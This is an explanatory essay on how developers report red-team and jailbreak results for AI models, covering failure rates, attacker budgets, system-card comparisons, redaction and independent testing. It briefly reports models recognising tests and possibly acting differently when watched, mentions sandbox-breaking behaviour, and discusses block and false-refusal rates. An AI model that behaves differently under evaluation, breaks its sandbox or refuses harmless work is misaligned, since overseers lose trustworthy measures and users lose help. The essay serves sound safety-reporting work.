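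Testers may soon need to record whether the model appeared to recognise the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, a red team will underestimate how often it fails in ordinary use. A separate classifier that only scores text is less likely to have this problem, which is another reason to report results by layer.

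### Rewriting two weak claims

Suppose a developer tests its assistant with 1,000 attempts, two of which obtain a harmful answer, and announces that the assistant is "99.8% safe". A more honest version might read:

> Between 1 and 12 March, ten paid testers attacked version 4.2 of the assistant with all classifiers on and account bans off. Our threat model was a novice with two weeks to spend. The testers had ordinary chat access, knew how the classifiers worked and could revise their prompts after each reply. They spent 200 hours and made 1,000 attempts, ten on each of 100 harmful biology requests. Two attempts (0.2%) obtained a harmful answer, with a 95% interval of 0.02% to 0.72%, assuming independent attempts. Two biologists graded every attempt, and a third decided the four on which they disagreed. With the classifiers at the same threshold, the assistant refused 30 of 1,000 harmless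 biology questions. We have since retrained the input classifier and have not yet repeated the test.

This is much longer, but most of the added length prevents a particular misreading. "99.8% safe" sounds like it describes ordinary use, but the test measured deliberate attacks on one subject. The last sentence also keeps the developer from taking credit for an untested repair.

The interval still depends on how the failures are spread across requests. If both failures came from the same request, one of the 100 requests failed at least once in ten attempts, and the interval for that rate is 0.03% to 5.4%. The developer should report the failure rates per attempt and per request, because an attacker can repeat a request.

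Someone who reads "99.8% safe" might expect 100 harmful answers from 50,000 real attacks. The interval alone gives a range of about 12 to 360, and the number could be much higher if attackers shared a prompt that worked.

It also helps to report failure rates instead of success rates, because success rates can make a large improvement look small. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the rate at which the model resisted one kind of prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of less than four percentage points. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of its previous level.

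"No universal jailbreak found" needs a different rewrite, because there is no failure rate to report:

> Twelve contractors with experience of jailbreaking spent 600 hours over four weeks looking for one method that would get detailed answers to at least eight of our ten chemistry questions. None succeeded, and the best method got detailed answers to five. The contractors used the public version of the assistant with bans turned off, knew how its classifiers worked and did not use automated search. Two chemists graded the answers. We did not change the system during the test.

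Assuming these contractors would find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 600 hours without finding one gives a 95% upper bound of about one every 200 hours. At that rate, a similar team would have a 63% chance of finding one in 200 hours, so the result doesn't rule out that a determined team could soon break the system.

The report should include the best partial attack method, because safeguards that let through five answers out of ten are much closer to failure than safeguards that let through none. Anthropic did this well when it disclosed, at the launch of Fable 5, that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's warning not to treat its zeros as a certificate of safety is also a good example to follow.

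Some claims contain no bound. Anthropic concluded from its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". On its own, that phrase could mean ten hours of expert work or ten thousand.

### What recent system cards report

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic published one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra two days later. The table compares the disclosures in Anthropic's summary and introduction with those in OpenAI's overview and account of its robustness tests.

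| Field | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Final versions of the model unless stated otherwise | A dated log of changes; older models' scores may come from later versions |
| Layers | Each section states which configuration Anthropic tested | Jailbreak tests on the model alone, without production safeguards |
| Threat model | Misuse such as developing biological weapons or attacking infrastructure | Requests about biology, violence and cybersecurity |
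| Attacks and budget | Internal and external tests of robustness | Fixed prompts, plus adaptive conversations with results by number of attempts |
| Tester access | Outside evaluators tested versions with and without harmlessness training | Automated attackers could read replies and adjust |
| Result and interval | No evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" | Refusal rates with 95% intervals for fixed prompts |
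| Grading | A severity scale for jailbreaks | Whether a response could meaningfully help with harm |
| False refusals | Fewer than Fable 5 had at launch; blocks likelier than with Opus 5 | Fewer unnecessary refusals than earlier models |
| Fixes and new tests | Updated safeguards, with a wider safety margin | Old jailbreaks repeated, plus new automated red teaming |

OpenAI's multi-turn test is especially useful because it accounts for the attacker's budget. The model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it resists all *n*. A model that resists 99.8% of independent attempts would resist all of 100 attempts only 82% of the time, so a graph of results by budget is much more informative than the single-attempt rate alone. Half of OpenAI's fixed prompts came from an attacker that had not generated any training data, which is a good check on whether the model learned only to refuse familiar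 attacks.

The comparison with older models is less convincing. Attacking programs generated the fixed prompts to defeat GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected the earlier models to do poorly on them. Attacks that worked on the old model tend to exaggerate the new model's improvement, even if the new model is more robust.

OpenAI says that these tests cover only one layer, so the results are not a residual failure rate for the product. In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic similarly discloses that it tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Anthropic's summary includes the result that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often in these tests than any other model it evaluated, which the company could easily have left out.

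Anthropic deserves credit for labelling the configuration in each section of the Fable 5.1 card, but its description of Mythos 5.1 is confusing. The summary describes Mythos as the same model as Fable with "more permissive safeguards", while the section on testing describes it as having none. The difference matters to anyone using Mythos as the baseline for calculating how many attacks Fable's safeguards stopped.

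"Critical severity jailbreak" also differs from "universal jailbreak", the term Anthropic used when it launched Fable 5. A jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale depends partly on what attackers gain beyond existing tools, so a method could work on almost every request and still fall below critical. The statement about Fable 5.1 therefore does not rule out a universal jailbreak, although it may be a better guide to harm.

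Both companies have updated their documentation in some respects. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark after finding a configuration error. It also added a warning to the alignment section of Astra's card that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The same warning applies to jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards and addenda for later versions, so readers don't have to assume that an old result still applies.

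#### Reporting fewer or more blocks

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable and Mythos are again the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

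A fall in blocks isn't evidence of robustness, although a better classifier could block fewer exchanges and also be more robust. Suppose the old system blocked 1,000 exchanges, 20 of them harmful, and the new one blocks 450 of the same exchanges. Blocks fall by 55% whether the new system still stops all 20 harmful exchanges or only 10. To compare robustness, readers would also need attack results for both versions on the same test.

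In its card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI presented the opposite change as an improvement. The model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI admitted that this could inconvenience harmless users. The increase could come from catching more attacks or from refusing more harmless work that looks similar. Neither company's figure shows how many attacks got through.

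OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which the company discloses "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and says that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response. He praises OpenAI for reporting this plainly. Such a disclosure belongs under failures found and fixed. Changing a refusal boundary can also increase false refusals, so the entry is most useful alongside new measurements of both the jailbreak success rate and the false refusal rate.

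### How much to disclose

A detailed report lets other people repeat the attacks, find out whether the harmful requests were easy to refuse, and dispute the grader's judgments. Readers can't know what a success rate means unless the report defines harm, and Wan and colleagues found that many papers don't define it.

The same details could help an attacker. AISI's ten-minute jailbreak, for example, relied on a published weakness. A published prompt might still work on the tested system or a competitor's. A breakdown by subject can reveal where the safeguards are weakest, even if the report includes no prompts.

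Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker knows how a system works and rely only on a secret key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. This argument for openness applies only partly to classifiers. A developer can safely describe a design that still resists people who understand it, as Anthropic did for the participants in its bounty. But finding and fixing a classifier's blind spots is harder than replacing a key, because it may require new data and retraining.

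The dispute is easier to settle one field at a time. The number of attempts, the interval, the grader's error rates and the number of false refusals help an attacker very little, while exact prompts, full transcripts and unfixed weaknesses help much more. The developer can therefore publish most of the template immediately and withhold the attacks until it has fixed the system. Before releasing them, it should also consider whether other companies' models are still vulnerable.

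A developer can report residual failures honestly by publishing a redacted report. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has sections on the scope of redactions, on review and on limitations. A redaction is much easier to trust if the developer states what kind of material it removed, why, and who has read the full version. For example, "We removed three prompts that still work" is more informative than an unexplained redaction, though it also reveals that three weaknesses remain.

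A developer can publish the totals and give regulators or outside evaluators the prompts, transcripts and grades in a confidential annex. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. An auditor could then confirm years later that the evidence was the same, without the public seeing it. The hash would not show that the original evidence was complete or correct, so someone independent would still have to read it.

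### Independent testers and legal duties

Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. Its staff know the system best, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Outside testers reduce this conflict without removing it. OpenAI evaluated Astra's resistance to prompt injection with Gray Swan, which develops automated red-teaming tools. Such a firm may want future work from the companies whose systems it tests. A government body such as AISI doesn't need their business, but it depends on their cooperation for early access.

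Testers can manage these conflicts of interest with published rules. The tester's fee should not depend on the result, its staff should not hold shares in the developer, and the contract should let it publish unfavourable findings after a fixed delay. A report should also disclose who chose the tester and whether the tester sells safeguards or other services to the developer.

Developers should list every outside test they commission, including any that they don't describe in detail. Suppose five teams each have a 60% chance of finding a jailbreak. There is a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one team finds nothing, and a developer that reported only that team's test could claim that independent experts had failed to break the system. Registering each test with a third party before it starts would make such selective reporting harder.

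The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-society group, asked for better reporting in its comments on draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute (CDT, 2024). It wanted developers to document how robust their guardrails were and to tell companies building on their models how uncertain it was that the assessments still applied. It also wanted red teams to include subject experts and to work in realistic deployment settings. The institute issued a second draft for public comment in January 2025, as NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

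The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code asks them to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, and to publish a summary if the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions.

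California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act takes a similar approach to redaction. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic says it uses a single compliance framework to document how it meets both the Californian and European requirements, and that it also engages outside evaluators under this framework.

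Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. He proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and would let regulators block a release if the risk is unacceptable. He would also give independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's internal operations. They could then see abandoned tests, unscored answers and fixes that nobody retested, which even a carefully completed template might omit. The evaluators would still need rules about who pays them and what they may publish.
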